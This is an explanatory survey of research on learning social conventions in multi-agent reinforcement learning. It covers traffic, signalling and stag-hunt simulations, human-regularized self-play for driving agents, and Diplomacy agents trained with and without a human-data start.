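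## Simulation experiments on traffic, signalling and shared hunts

The games solved by hand so far had two or three actions and exact gradients. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) tested whether a few recorded actions can also steer neural networks towards the right convention. Their paper, *Learning Social Conventions in Markov Games*, is an early version of the study that contains the basin theorem.

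The experiments used artificial societies because nobody can write down every convention of a real one. A group of agents trained by self-play until its behaviour settled, and a sample of its actions was recorded. A new agent then trained separately, with only that sample as evidence of the group's behaviour, before joining the group. The reward it earned there showed whether it had learned the group's convention.

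The training method is called observationally augmented self-play. Each update adds the gradient of the cloning objective to the ordinary policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta^{\text{reward}} + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the sample of recorded states and actions. Here λ weights the cloning objective rather than a KL penalty, and it was 1 in all three experiments. For comparison, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some agents by self-play without the sample and others by cloning alone. They also measured how well agents did with the partners they had trained with.

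### Three games with a known convention

In the traffic game, ten agents move around a grid. Each sees only the agents near it and the direction of its own goal. An agent gains 1 point for reaching its goal, and loses 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Twenty training runs produced the left-hand and right-hand groups described earlier, and an agent earned much less when it was moved from one kind of group to the other. Given a fairly small sample of recorded actions, a new agent learned the correct side and earned almost as much as an agent that had trained with the group. A behavioural clone trained on the same sample did not match this result.

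The traffic game also had a bad equilibrium in which agents never moved, and they could get stuck in it when collisions carried the full penalty from the beginning. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore raised the penalty gradually over the first half of the 800,000 training episodes. Starting from a clone of moving drivers might have avoided the problem, but they did not try this.

The second game has many more possible conventions. A speaker sees which of three coloured landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to move to that landmark. Both earn more the closer the listener gets. A working code needs a different symbol for each landmark, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 such codes, all equally good. Speakers and listeners from separate runs scored poorly together, while agents trained with a small sample of their partners' code scored well.

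Cloning alone was enough for the speaker, which faces only three situations. A sample that includes each landmark once therefore contains the whole code. The listener has to know which way to move from every position after every symbol, and its clone did badly, scoring below the range of the published chart when trained on fewer than 1,024 recorded actions. Self-play can teach a listener to navigate, since this doesn't depend on the code, and the sample then only has to show what the three symbols mean. This also explains the traffic result, where self-play teaches an agent to avoid collisions and reach its goals, and the recorded actions only need to show whether to choose left or right.

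In each of these games, the conventions were equally good. The third game, a Stag Hunt on an 8 × 8 grid, has a better convention that self-play rarely reaches. Two agents share the grid with two plants and a stag. A plant gives 1 to the agent that steps on it. The stag gives 5 to each agent if both step on it at the same moment, and nothing otherwise. As in the two-action hunt, agents that don't hunt often enough at the start learn the safe option, and self-play under these rewards did not reach joint hunting in any run.

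To obtain partners that did hunt, Lerer and Peysakhovich temporarily made plants worthless and gave a reward of 0.1 for stepping on the stag alone. They recorded the actions of the resulting hunters and used them to train new agents under the original rewards. With a moderate number of recorded actions, the new agents often learned to hunt, and earned almost as much as two hunters that had trained together. They also earned more than pairs that had trained together under the original rewards without recorded actions. The recordings led agents to a convention that self-play had never found in this game, whereas in the first two games they helped agents settle on one of the conventions that self-play could find anyway.

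### Why the recorded actions stay in the loss

The basin theorem concerns data used only at the start, but in these experiments the data influenced every update. One reason, mentioned earlier, is that fitting a network to a few actions changes its behaviour in other states too. The other comes from how Lerer and Peysakhovich define the problem. Ideally, an agent would consider every equilibrium of the game and choose the one that makes the recorded actions most likely:

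$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi(a \mid s) \quad\text{subject to each } \pi_i \text{ being a best response to the others.}$$

All but the smallest games have too many equilibria to list, so adding the two gradients is a practical substitute. The policy gradient pushes towards an equilibrium, and the cloning gradient pushes towards one that fits the data. This method can work with far fewer observations than cloning alone because the data is in effect used to select among equilibria rather than among all possible policies.

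The substitute can create false equilibria, which disappear if λ fades to zero. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared fixed and fading weights and found little difference, though they give no figures. Of their experiments, this comes closest to testing initialisation. If an agent keeps the convention after λ has faded, the reward alone must be enough to keep the agent following it. But the recorded actions influenced the agent while it learned to play, so the comparison does not show what would happen to a network that was first cloned and then trained only through self-play.

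### Actions recorded without their circumstances

A recorded action is useful for cloning only if the record also contains what the person was responding to. An observer at the roadside can see which side cars keep to, but not what each driver saw. Tucker and colleagues' method, adversarial self-play, uses both paired data, which records each action with its situation, and unpaired data, which records the action alone.

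The new agent's training loss has a third term in addition to the self-play and cloning losses. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's outputs from recorded ones. The agent's loss falls when the discriminator fails to tell them apart, so training pushes the agent to produce each output about as often as the existing society does.

These frequencies rule out many policies. With 6 equally likely situations and 3 actions, there are $3^6 = 729$ deterministic policies. If the society uses each action in two of the situations, only $6!/(2!\,2!\,2!) = 90$ policies match the frequencies. If it uses one action in four situations and each of the others in one, only 30 policies match. Unpaired data therefore help most when the society favours some actions over others.

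Unpaired data can't show which action belongs to which situation. In the signalling game above, they would reveal which three of the 20 symbols a society uses, which reduces the possible codes from 6,840 to 6. They can't distinguish between those 6, because all of them use the same symbols equally often. One paired example would leave 2 codes, and a second would leave 1. Without the unpaired data, an agent would need a paired example for every landmark.

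Tucker and colleagues found this pattern in a related game. A speaker sees a listener's position and sends the listener a vector of 128 numbers at every step, and the listener has to reach a target in a fixed location. They trained one speaker-listener pair as the existing society, then trained new agents with 4,096 unpaired messages and up to 6 paired examples. With zero or one paired example, the discriminator could not determine what each message meant. With two, three or four, adversarial self-play produced significantly better mixed teams than observationally augmented self-play or cloning.

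The same thing happened with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it. The convention here is the code, and the test is whether one network can reconstruct an image that another compressed. When Tucker and colleagues trained a new network on handwritten digits using only unpaired codes, its codes formed clusters shaped like the original network's, but the clusters stood for the wrong digits, which eight paired examples corrected.

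In a third test, three agents had to divide three levers among themselves according to their identity numbers, and adversarial self-play again did best when given a few paired examples. In all three tests, at some number of paired examples, it did as well as the other methods did with twice as many. The advantage disappeared once paired examples were plentiful. Too few unpaired examples can do harm, because the discriminator then pushes the agent to repeat the handful of actions in those examples. As in the earlier experiments, the paired examples remained in the loss throughout training.

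### A penalty towards human drivers

The existing society in all of these tests consisted of trained networks, whereas driving simulators include people, but only as recordings. Most of the work uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. A simulator takes the road layout and each car's starting position and destination from a recorded scene. A learned policy can then drive every car, or drive one while the others replay their recorded paths.

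Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, added a KL penalty to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, and called the result Human-Regularized PPO. The penalty is $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$ with λ at 0.06. A car earns 1 if it comes within two metres of its destination before the episode ends, and nothing otherwise. A car that crashes or leaves the road disappears from the scene, so it can't earn the reward. The reward has no terms for lanes, distances or speed.

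The reference policy $\tau$ is a clone of human driving in 200 scenes, or about 30 minutes of driving. Cornelisse and Vinitsky copied only the drivers of the recording cars, because the sensors measured the surrounding traffic less accurately. The clone matched 97–99% of the recorded actions, but when it drove a randomly chosen car in the same scenes, it reached the destination only 52% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from the simulator, which allows only 651 combinations of steering and acceleration. In a separate test, when the recorded human actions were rounded to those combinations, a randomly chosen car reached its destination only 68% of the time.

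The table gives results for 10,000 scenes that the agents had not trained on.

| Agent | Reaches destination among replayed cars | Collides with copies of itself | Collides with replayed cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 14.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play, no penalty | 67.4% | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Self-play, penalty | 76.3% | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Trained among replayed cars, no penalty | 71.7% | 13.2% | 19.5% |
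| Trained among replayed cars, penalty | 72.7% | 10.3% | 11.4% |

When recorded drivers replaced the self-play agents' copies, the agents' collision rate tripled without the penalty and roughly doubled, from a lower level, with it. The difference was largest where cars had to coordinate. In the 200 training scenes, unpenalised agents whose paths crossed at least one other car's collided 40–65% of the time in replayed traffic. The penalised agents' collision rate was only 5–8 percentage points higher in replayed traffic than among their own copies.

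The penalised self-play agents also reached their destinations most often, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky conclude that self-play trains agents better than driving among replayed cars. The collision figures support this less clearly, since penalised agents trained among replayed cars hit fewer of them.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured realism by comparing each car's path with the recorded one in the training scenes. The average deviation was 0.54 for agents trained with the penalty, 1.32 for those trained without it and 0.31 for the clone. The agents trained with the penalty also left the road much less often than cars replaying the recorded actions in the simulator, so reinforcement learning removed many of the errors in the data.

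The main runs used a single random seed. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky repeated the training with ten seeds on 50 scenes, the average collision rate was 5.0% with the penalty and 3.3% without it. These rates resemble those for driving among copies, where the penalty offers little benefit, but they don't show how much the results among replayed cars vary from run to run.

None of the runs started reinforcement learning from the clone without a penalty. The experiment therefore shows the effect of continually penalising departures from human driving, but it does not isolate the effect of starting from the clone.

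### A larger model as the reference

A clone trained on 30 minutes of driving captures only roughly how people drive. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a motion model trained on about 500,000 scenes. The model predicts every road user's next short movement from a list of 200. It takes the whole scene as input, while the policy learning to drive receives only what is near its own car. Both assign probabilities to the same list of movements, so training can compare them directly.

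The basic reward pays for reaching the destination and deducts 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Chang and colleagues tried two ways of adding the motion model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. One is an extra reward of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ for each movement, which is higher for movements that the model considers likely. The other is a KL penalty with the learner first. The two are closely related, because

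$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\right] + H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the learner's entropy. The penalty thus contains the likelihood reward plus a reward for variety. With the likelihood reward alone, a learner does best by always choosing the single most likely movement, even where people do several different things.

The results fit this account. Realism, on the same 0-to-1 scale, was 0.70 with the basic reward, 0.69 with the likelihood reward added and 0.73 with the KL penalty added. The likelihood reward on its own also reduced the learner's entropy during training. With the KL penalty, the agents no longer needed a reward for reaching the destination, and removing that reward raised realism to 0.74.

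Chang and colleagues compared their method with plain self-play, their own rerun of Human-Regularized PPO, and two motion models that imitate recorded traffic. One of the motion models, CAT-K, was the reference.

| Method | Realism | Collisions | Leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no penalty | 0.710 | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Human-Regularized PPO, rerun | 0.716 | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Self-play with motion model as reference | 0.741 | 3.6% | 5.6% |
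| SMART (imitation) | 0.720 | 17% | 13% |
| CAT-K (imitation) | 0.766 | 6% | 9% |

Self-play with the motion model produced more human-like driving than the other self-play methods, but not clearly safer driving. The collision rates of the three self-play methods differ by less than their margins of error. They also come from traffic in which the policy drives all the cars, so they measure how well it avoids collisions with copies of itself.

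Human-Regularized PPO barely improved on plain self-play here, which seems to conflict with the earlier result. The rerun used a clone of the full dataset, so a shortage of human data is not the explanation. But the penalty had a weight of only 0.01, because larger weights made training unstable. With the motion model, training remained stable at weights up to 1. The comparison between the clone and the motion model therefore changes the penalty weight as well as the quality of the reference.

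Another of their tests suggests that the reference's quality matters less than one might expect. A motion model with a tenth of the parameters scored only 0.636 for realism, but agents trained with it as the reference reached 0.732. Again, no reinforcement-learning run started from cloned parameters.

### Thirty minutes of driving, sixty years of practice

Cornelisse and colleagues, whose main results appeared earlier, returned to the 30-minute clone with a much faster simulator. Their agents practised for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one graphics card. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The KL penalty took the reference policy as its first argument, as in Human-Regularized PPO, with λ set to 0.075. The baselines were self-play without the KL penalty and SMART models trained on various amounts of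 data.

The clone drove poorly, completing only 37% of its journeys among replayed cars without a collision or leaving the road. Agents trained with it as a reference completed 97%. Agents trained without any human data also completed 97%, so the penalty did not make agents more successful overall. It reduced at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%, as reported earlier, but increased the share of scenes in which the agent left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%.

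More human data brought little further benefit. The at-fault rate was 0.6% with three hours of data and 0.8% with thirty. A clone trained on only ten minutes of data lowered the at-fault rate to 1.4% but raised the total collision rate from 2.7% to 3.9%.

The 30-minute figure covers only the driving that the clone copied. The agents also practised on road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. These scenes mattered a great deal, as agents with the same clone but only ten scenes to practise on caused collisions in 14% of tests.

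Much of the penalty's effect was on speed. Agents without it finished a journey in 38 steps on average, and agents with it took 64. The penalty reduced the average difference between the agent's and the recorded driver's positions along the route from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, while the sideways error fell only from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. Crashes were also less violent with the penalty, as 2% of the collisions that penalised agents caused changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for unpenalised agents.

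The reward encourages speeding because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. The discount factor here is 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 is worth about 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. Driving at a human pace therefore lowers a car's discounted reward by about 0.15, and among copies that drive equally fast, nothing in the reward makes up for the loss.

### What replayed traffic can measure

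Slower driving may have helped simply by leaving more room. Replayed cars never brake for the agent, so an agent that keeps its distance will hit fewer of them, whether or not it has learned the drivers' conventions. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their agents among rule-based cars that do slow down for the car in front, using the 200 test scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed others most often.

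The advantage of the penalty disappeared with rule-based cars. Among agents that had practised on 10,000 scenes, the 30-minute clone reduced the at-fault rate from 4.1% to 2.4% with replayed cars. With rule-based cars, the rate was 3.2% without human data and 3.5% with it, a difference within the margin of error. The rule-based cars follow no human conventions beyond keeping a safe gap, so this test can't measure whether the agents had learned any others. Still, the result makes it harder to treat the improvement with replayed cars as a measure of coordination with people.

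The recorded scenes also settle some conventions in advance. Each car starts where a real car was and heads for where that car went, which usually puts it on the correct side of the road. The agents in these tests therefore probably don't differ in whether they drive on the left or right, the clearest example of a convention. The remaining differences are in speed, following distance and who gives way. Some of these are conventions, and others are habits that any cautious driver would share.

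In the artificial societies, by contrast, the conventions are unmistakable, the partners react, and a low score after a successful training run has an obvious cause. But the partners are networks that each follow one convention consistently, and the recorded actions contain none of the disagreement found among real drivers.

Neither group of experiments isolates the effect of starting from a cloned policy. *NOMAD*, the driving method in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), does start from a cloned policy when it begins self-play on a new city's map, but it also applies a KL penalty towards a pretrained policy. In Singapore it reached a realism score of about 0.76. With neither the cloned starting policy nor the penalty, agents still succeeded in 99% of their journeys, but their realism levelled off between 0.65 and 0.70. The comparison removes both at once,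 so it can't separate their effects.

Together, the driving studies cover three of the four possible combinations:

| | Random start | Cloned start |
|---|---|---|
| **No penalty** | Plain self-play | Not tested |
| **KL penalty** | Human-Regularized PPO, self-play with a motion model, the 30-minute method | NOMAD |

Starting reinforcement learning from a cloned policy is untested. If the theory holds, a car trained this way would probably still keep to its side of the road but learn to drive faster than people do.

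## Diplomacy training runs with and without a human start

Diplomacy researchers have several times trained agents from a cloned start with no later penalty, which the driving studies did not do. In one case they also ran almost the same method from random parameters. Some of their runs kept human moves available throughout training, so readers can compare a human start alone with one followed by continued access to those moves.

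### A game of matching orders

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Seven powers begin with three or four units each, and a power wins when it controls 18 centres. On each movement turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, including another power's. Fleets can also carry armies across water. All units are equally strong and a province has room for only one, so a lone attacker fails against a lone defender, but an attacker with one supporter has a strength of two and drives the defender out. In the no-press version, players cannot send each other messages.

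Suppose an English army occupies Burgundy, and France and Germany both want to remove it. France has an army in Paris and Germany has one in Munich, both next to Burgundy. If the French army advances and the German army supports it, the English army has to leave. The attack also works if the German army advances with French support. But a support order names one move and has no effect if the other player orders something else. If both armies advance, each attacks with a strength of one and fails, and if both give support, neither advances. Each country would rather move its own army into Burgundy, but both prefer either plan to a failed attack. The two plans are therefore separate equilibria, and neither player can ask which one the other intends.

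Players can still signal through their orders. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe several signals, such as supporting a foreign unit to propose an alliance, or ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit may enter, to propose a draw. These signals are conventions in Lewis's sense, because other orders could have come to mean the same things.

Most of the scores below use a formula that divides the points in a drawn game. A player with $C_i$ supply centres receives

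$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2},$$

and an outright winner receives everything. A player who finishes with 10 centres while the other six have 4 each scores 100/196, or about 51%.

The 1-vs-6 score can help distinguish weakness from incompatibility. If two agents differ only in strength, the stronger one should score more than 14.3% among six copies of the weaker one. If each agent scores less than 14.3% among six copies of the other, a difference in strength can't explain both results, and the agents probably play in incompatible ways.

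### DipNet after self-play

Paquette and colleagues collected 156,468 human games and trained a network called DipNet to predict the players' orders. It predicted 61.3% of individual orders correctly when given the player's preceding orders for that turn, and 23.5% of complete sets of orders.

They then continued training DipNet through self-play with A2C, a policy-gradient method that compares the rewards an agent receives with a value network's forecast of them. One network played all seven powers for about a million steps. The reward was the average of a score for supply centres gained and lost and a score for the final result. It did not refer to human play, so this was a case of initialisation.

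Self-play brought no clear improvement. On TrueSkill, a rating system that can handle games with many players, the clone scored 28.1 and the A2C agent 27.4, a difference that Paquette and colleagues do not consider significant. The A2C agent won 14.0% of games outright against six clones, while the clone won 6.2% against six A2C agents. These percentages leave out draws, so the 14.0% doesn't mean that the A2C agent did slightly worse than the one-in-seven share expected of equal players.

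Two later papers retested the same agents using scores that also count draws: *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) and *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020).

| Test | One A2C agent among six clones | One clone among six A2C agents |
|---|---|---|
| Paquette and colleagues (outright wins) | 14.0% | 6.2% |
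| Anthony and colleagues (score) | 15.1% | 8.3% |
| Gray and colleagues (score) | 18.9% | 6.7% |

Researchers who cite this result summarise it differently. Anthony and colleagues say that A2C did not significantly improve DipNet, which agrees with the ratings. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) say that the A2C agent became stronger among self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitate people. The table doesn't support the second claim, since the A2C agent did at least as well among copies of DipNet as DipNet itself would have.

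Games against other clones slightly support this. Anthony and colleagues trained their own imitation network, and against six copies of it the A2C agent scored 15.3% and DipNet 16.3%. Against six copies of a clone that Gray and colleagues trained, the two scored 10.5% and 11.6%. The A2C agent may have learned to exploit DipNet's particular mistakes and become slightly worse at playing with other human-like agents. But a loss of about one percentage point is much smaller than the 2022 summary suggests, and the difference in the test with Gray and colleagues' clone is within the margin of error.

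Self-play had a clearer effect on cooperation. Paquette and colleagues examined orders supporting another power's units, both in 1,000 games among copies of each agent and in human games. They counted a support order as effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it.

| Players | Share of support orders that help a foreign unit | Share of those that are effective |
|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
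| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| Clone | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| A2C agent | 9.1% | 5.3% |

The A2C agent offered foreign support more often than the clone, but the support was about half as likely to matter. Each agent played with copies of itself, so a switch to an equally good convention would not explain the drop. Paquette and colleagues compare it to the failure of simple policy-gradient learners to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Supporting a foreign unit uses up the supporting unit's turn, and the order is wasted unless the other player makes the matching move. An agent whose partners seldom match its support gets little reward for learning when to offer it.

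These figures are weaker evidence of drift away from human play. Support was effective more often for the clone than for people playing without messages, and less often for the A2C agent, by about the same margin. Two thirds of the games in the collection allowed private messages, so the clone may have copied joint attacks that people had arranged in messages it could not see.

Anthony and colleagues used a different measure, counting a support order as successful if the other power gave the order it was meant to help. An A2C agent offered foreign support less often than the clone, but its support succeeded more often. They also found that A2C made neighbouring powers less likely to be at peace, and made peace on one turn a poorer predictor of peace on the next. One would expect this if self-play removed the habit of keeping truces.

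### Keeping human moves among the candidates

Anthony and colleagues replaced policy gradients with best response policy iteration. This method begins with a policy network and a value network trained on human games. A search procedure then chooses each move in new games, and the networks learn to predict those moves and the final results. The improved networks guide the search in the next round.

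The search procedure, sampled best response, approximates a best response for one turn. For each player, it draws a number of candidate actions from a candidate policy, where an action is a full set of orders for that player's units. It also draws possible orders $b_1, \dots, b_B$ for the other six players from a base policy. It then estimates the value of each candidate $c$ in position $s$ as

$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} \hat{V}\bigl(T(s, (c, b_k))\bigr),$$

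where $T$ gives the position that results from the orders and $\hat{V}$ is the value network's estimate for the player. The player chooses the candidate with the highest average. In training, the search used 16 candidates and only two samples of the other players' orders.

The candidate policy acts as a regulariser, because the search can choose only actions drawn from it. An action with candidate probability 0.2 appears among 16 draws about 97% of the time, while one with probability 0.001 appears 1.6% of the time. An action's chance of being chosen is at most 16 times its candidate probability, so the KL divergence of the new policy from the candidate policy is at most $\log 16$, or about 2.8.

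If the candidates always come from the original clone, this limit applies in every round, and the network that learns from the search can move further from the clone only through errors in learning. If they come from the latest policy instead, an action can become up to 16 times as likely in one round and 256 times as likely in two, so there is soon effectively no limit on how far the learner can move. Drawing half the candidates from each policy keeps common human moves available while allowing the learner to adopt new ones.

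The candidate policy supplies the candidate moves but, unlike a KL penalty, does not influence the choice among them. A rare human move is therefore chosen over a common one if its estimated value is higher.

Anthony and colleagues compared these sources of candidates in runs that all began from the human clone. Each row below averages three versions of the algorithm, which differ in the base policy or value network they use. The last column shows one agent's score among players drawn from the final networks of all the runs.

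| Source of candidates | One agent among six DipNets | One DipNet among six agents | One agent among trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clone | 25.5% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Latest policy | 13.7% | 1.6% | 14.4% |
| Half from each | 21.4% | 1.5% | 15.5% |

With candidates from the latest policy alone, the agents did well among other trained agents but scored 13.7% among DipNets, where par is 14.3%. DipNet did very badly among these agents. By the test described earlier, two below-par scores suggest incompatible play, although the agents' score was only just below par. A human start was not enough to give these agents an advantage among human-like players, even after a great deal of training.

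By contrast, agents that drew only on the clone's moves scored far above par among DipNets but well below it among trained agents, probably because they could not learn enough new moves. Mixing the sources lowered the score by about four points among DipNets and raised it by about six among trained agents. Anthony and colleagues suggest that human candidates keep the learner's style close enough to DipNet's for it to do well among DipNets. Human candidates may also help by offering sensible moves that the latest policy would have missed.

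Training length mattered too. The agents in Anthony and colleagues' main experiments soon outplayed DipNet and then stopped improving against it, but they kept improving against other trained agents. In a separate run, the researchers trained their own clone with A2C. The trained agent's score against six copies of the original clone rose for about three million steps and then gradually declined. DipNet's training had lasted only about one million steps, so it may have ended before a similar decline began.

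### DORA and the agents with a human start

All the agents so far began as clones, so they can't show what the same training would have produced without human data. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin and colleagues trained agents both ways. Their learning method, deep Nash value iteration, repeats the following steps on each turn of a self-play game:

1. A proposal network suggests up to 50 candidate actions for each player.
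2. A value network estimates how good the positions after different combinations of those actions would be for each player.
3. A procedure called regret matching repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that would have done better against the other players' recent choices. After 256 repetitions, the result is treated as an approximate equilibrium for the turn.
4. The players usually act according to that equilibrium. The proposal network learns to predict its actions, and the value network learns to predict its value.

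Starting from random parameters is hard because useful actions in Diplomacy are extremely rare. In one test position, Austria had more than four million valid actions, and only two of them could drive out a French army and cut off its retreat to the east. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore added a step based on the double-oracle method. This step makes local changes to promising actions, such as giving new orders to a group of neighbouring units, and adds a changed action to the candidates if it does better against the current equilibrium.

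DORA is the agent trained from scratch with this extra step. HumanDNVI, which appeared earlier as DNVI, starts with proposal and value networks trained on human games, and both can change during training. HumanDNVI-NPU ("no proposal update") starts the same way, but its training games always use proposals from the original human-trained network. It also trains a second proposal network to predict the results of the search, and uses that network only after training.

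DORA's learning method can produce a strong player without human data. Bakhtin and colleagues also used it to train a version for a two-player variant of the game, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. In 26 games against leading human players, this version had an average score of 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. This result is consistent with theory, which predicts that human data isn't needed in a two-player zero-sum game.

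In the seven-player game, the main human-like opponent was SearchBot, which Gray and colleagues built by adding search to a clone of human play. On each turn, SearchBot uses regret matching to choose among the clone's most probable actions, and it uses no reinforcement learning. It is also a strong player, and scored 26.6% against people in 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website.

The table below shows 1-vs-6 scores, with the single agent in the row and the six copies in the column.

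| | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One SearchBot** | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| **One DORA** | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| **One HumanDNVI-NPU** | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA and SearchBot each scored less than 14.3% when playing among copies of the other, so a difference in strength can't explain the results. The same is true of DORA and HumanDNVI-NPU, which scored 2.2% and 3.2% among copies of each other. HumanDNVI-NPU's results with SearchBot, however, are what one would expect if HumanDNVI-NPU were simply the stronger player.

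Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA again with a different random seed. One of the two DORA agents scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% in the reverse test. The agents had the same rules, rewards and learning method, yet they could not play well together. This is a larger-scale version of two learners settling on different actions in the matching game. DORA's poor result with SearchBot therefore need not reflect anything peculiar about human play, since DORA did even worse with another DORA.

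Incompatible conventions may not be the whole explanation. A lone agent playing with six copies of an opponent reaches positions that its own training seldom covered, and its networks may misjudge them. Each of the six copies still plays mostly with copies of itself. Unmatched support orders and misjudged positions both lower the score, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which was responsible.

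### The value of the start alone

HumanDNVI scored 20.5% against six SearchBots after 100,000 training updates and 18.6% after 300,000. Both scores are well above DORA's 11.0%, but the two agents differed in more than their starting points. DORA trained for 600,000 updates and used the double-oracle step, which HumanDNVI lacked.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent from scratch for 300,000 updates without the double-oracle step, matching HumanDNVI in both respects. This agent scored 3.5% among SearchBots, where HumanDNVI scored 18.6%, and 13.6% among six DipNets, where HumanDNVI scored 25.3%.

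The human start therefore added about 15 points among SearchBots, but some of that advantage came from knowing good moves rather than from sharing conventions. When the agent trained from scratch received another 60,000 updates with the double-oracle step, still without human data, it found better moves that raised its score among the human-like SearchBots from 3.5% to 8.0%. DORA had far more time to find such moves, so the remaining gap of about eight points between it and HumanDNVI is probably a better measure of the conventions' value, though still a rough one because neither comparison holds skill constant.

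The human start also gave HumanDNVI a value network trained on human games, so it began with sensible estimates of which positions tend to lead to success. No run combined a cloned policy with a randomly initialised value network, or the reverse.

### Frozen proposals and longer training

HumanDNVI-NPU did better than HumanDNVI at every training length where both have scores. For comparison, the table includes two agents with the same network architecture but no reinforcement learning.

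| Agent | Training updates | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | none | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Clone with search | none | 48.1% | 13.9% |
| DORA | 600,000 | 22.8% | 11.0% |
| HumanDNVI | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| HumanDNVI | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |

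At 100,000 updates, freezing the proposals was worth about 14 points among SearchBots, and at 300,000 it was worth about 10.

Freezing the proposal network stops it from dropping orders that the clone would propose. In the attack on Burgundy, for example, the clone might propose orders for both plans. If HumanDNVI's training begins to favour the French advance, the German order to support it becomes more valuable. The search then chooses that pair of orders more often, and the proposal network learns to suggest them more often. Eventually, the orders for a German advance may drop out of the candidates. The search can then no longer choose them, so training games provide no evidence that they would work, and HumanDNVI has no double-oracle step that might bring them back.

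With frozen proposals, the orders for both plans remain available in every training game, even if the search chooses the French advance every time. The search can do this because there is no penalty for departing from the clone's probabilities. All seven players also choose from moves that are reasonably likely under the clone, which keeps the games closer to positions that human-like players reach. The value network therefore trains on more of these positions.

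HumanDNVI-NPU tests more than initialisation, because human data restrict its games throughout training. HumanDNVI tests a human start alone, and its much lower scores suggest that a good deal of the start's potential value is lost when training can change the proposals.

Freezing the proposals did not stop scores from falling with longer training. Between 50,000 and 300,000 updates, HumanDNVI-NPU's score fell by about eight points among SearchBots, a little more than twice the standard error of the difference, and by about ten among DipNets. HumanDNVI's drop of two points among SearchBots is too small to distinguish from luck, and its drop of five among DipNets is also uncertain. Still, every agent that Bakhtin and colleagues tested at more than one training length did worse after more training.

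Bakhtin and colleagues also combined HumanDNVI-NPU's value network with the original human proposals, both in training and in the final games. This agent scored 25.7% among SearchBots after 50,000 updates, 25.0% after 100,000 and 22.9% after 300,000. The drop is within the margin of error, so changes in the value network alone may have contributed little to the earlier decline. Using the trained proposals in the final games added nearly 11 points at 50,000 updates but less than 6 at 300,000, so the benefit of learning new proposals shrank among these human-like players as training went on.

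Early stopping probably helps because training corrects obvious errors sooner than it changes conventions. A move that throws away a supply centre is bad whichever plan the partners follow, so training discourages it strongly and consistently. At first, the other players in training still behave much like the clone, so what the learner picks up applies to human-like partners. Later, it adapts to copies that have also moved away from the clone's behaviour. Bakhtin and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, for example by tracking individual blunders and support patterns during training.

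None of the trained agents did better among DipNets than the clone with search, which had no reinforcement learning and scored 48.1%. HumanDNVI scored barely half that after 300,000 updates. Some of this gap may come from losing human conventions, but DipNet also makes many mistakes, and an agent that expects human-like mistakes can take advantage of them. Self-play teaches an agent to expect better opponents, so the agent could lose points among DipNets without becoming a worse partner for skilled people.

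### Limits of the comparison

SearchBot and DipNet are only stand-ins for people. Six copies of SearchBot all play the same way, whereas six people may follow different conventions or change their behaviour during a game. Like both opponents, the agents with a human start come from networks trained on human games, so some of their advantage over DORA may come from quirks that these networks share and people don't have.

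The choice of training length probably inflates HumanDNVI-NPU's score slightly, because its 36.3% is the highest of three checkpoints against the same opponent used for the headline result. This can't account for its lead over HumanDNVI, which is also large after the same number of updates. In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues retrained these agents and tested them in a mixed population of programs. The agents ranked in the same order, with HumanDNVI-NPU at 20%, HumanDNVI at 15% and DORA at 13%, but the human start alone made only a small difference.

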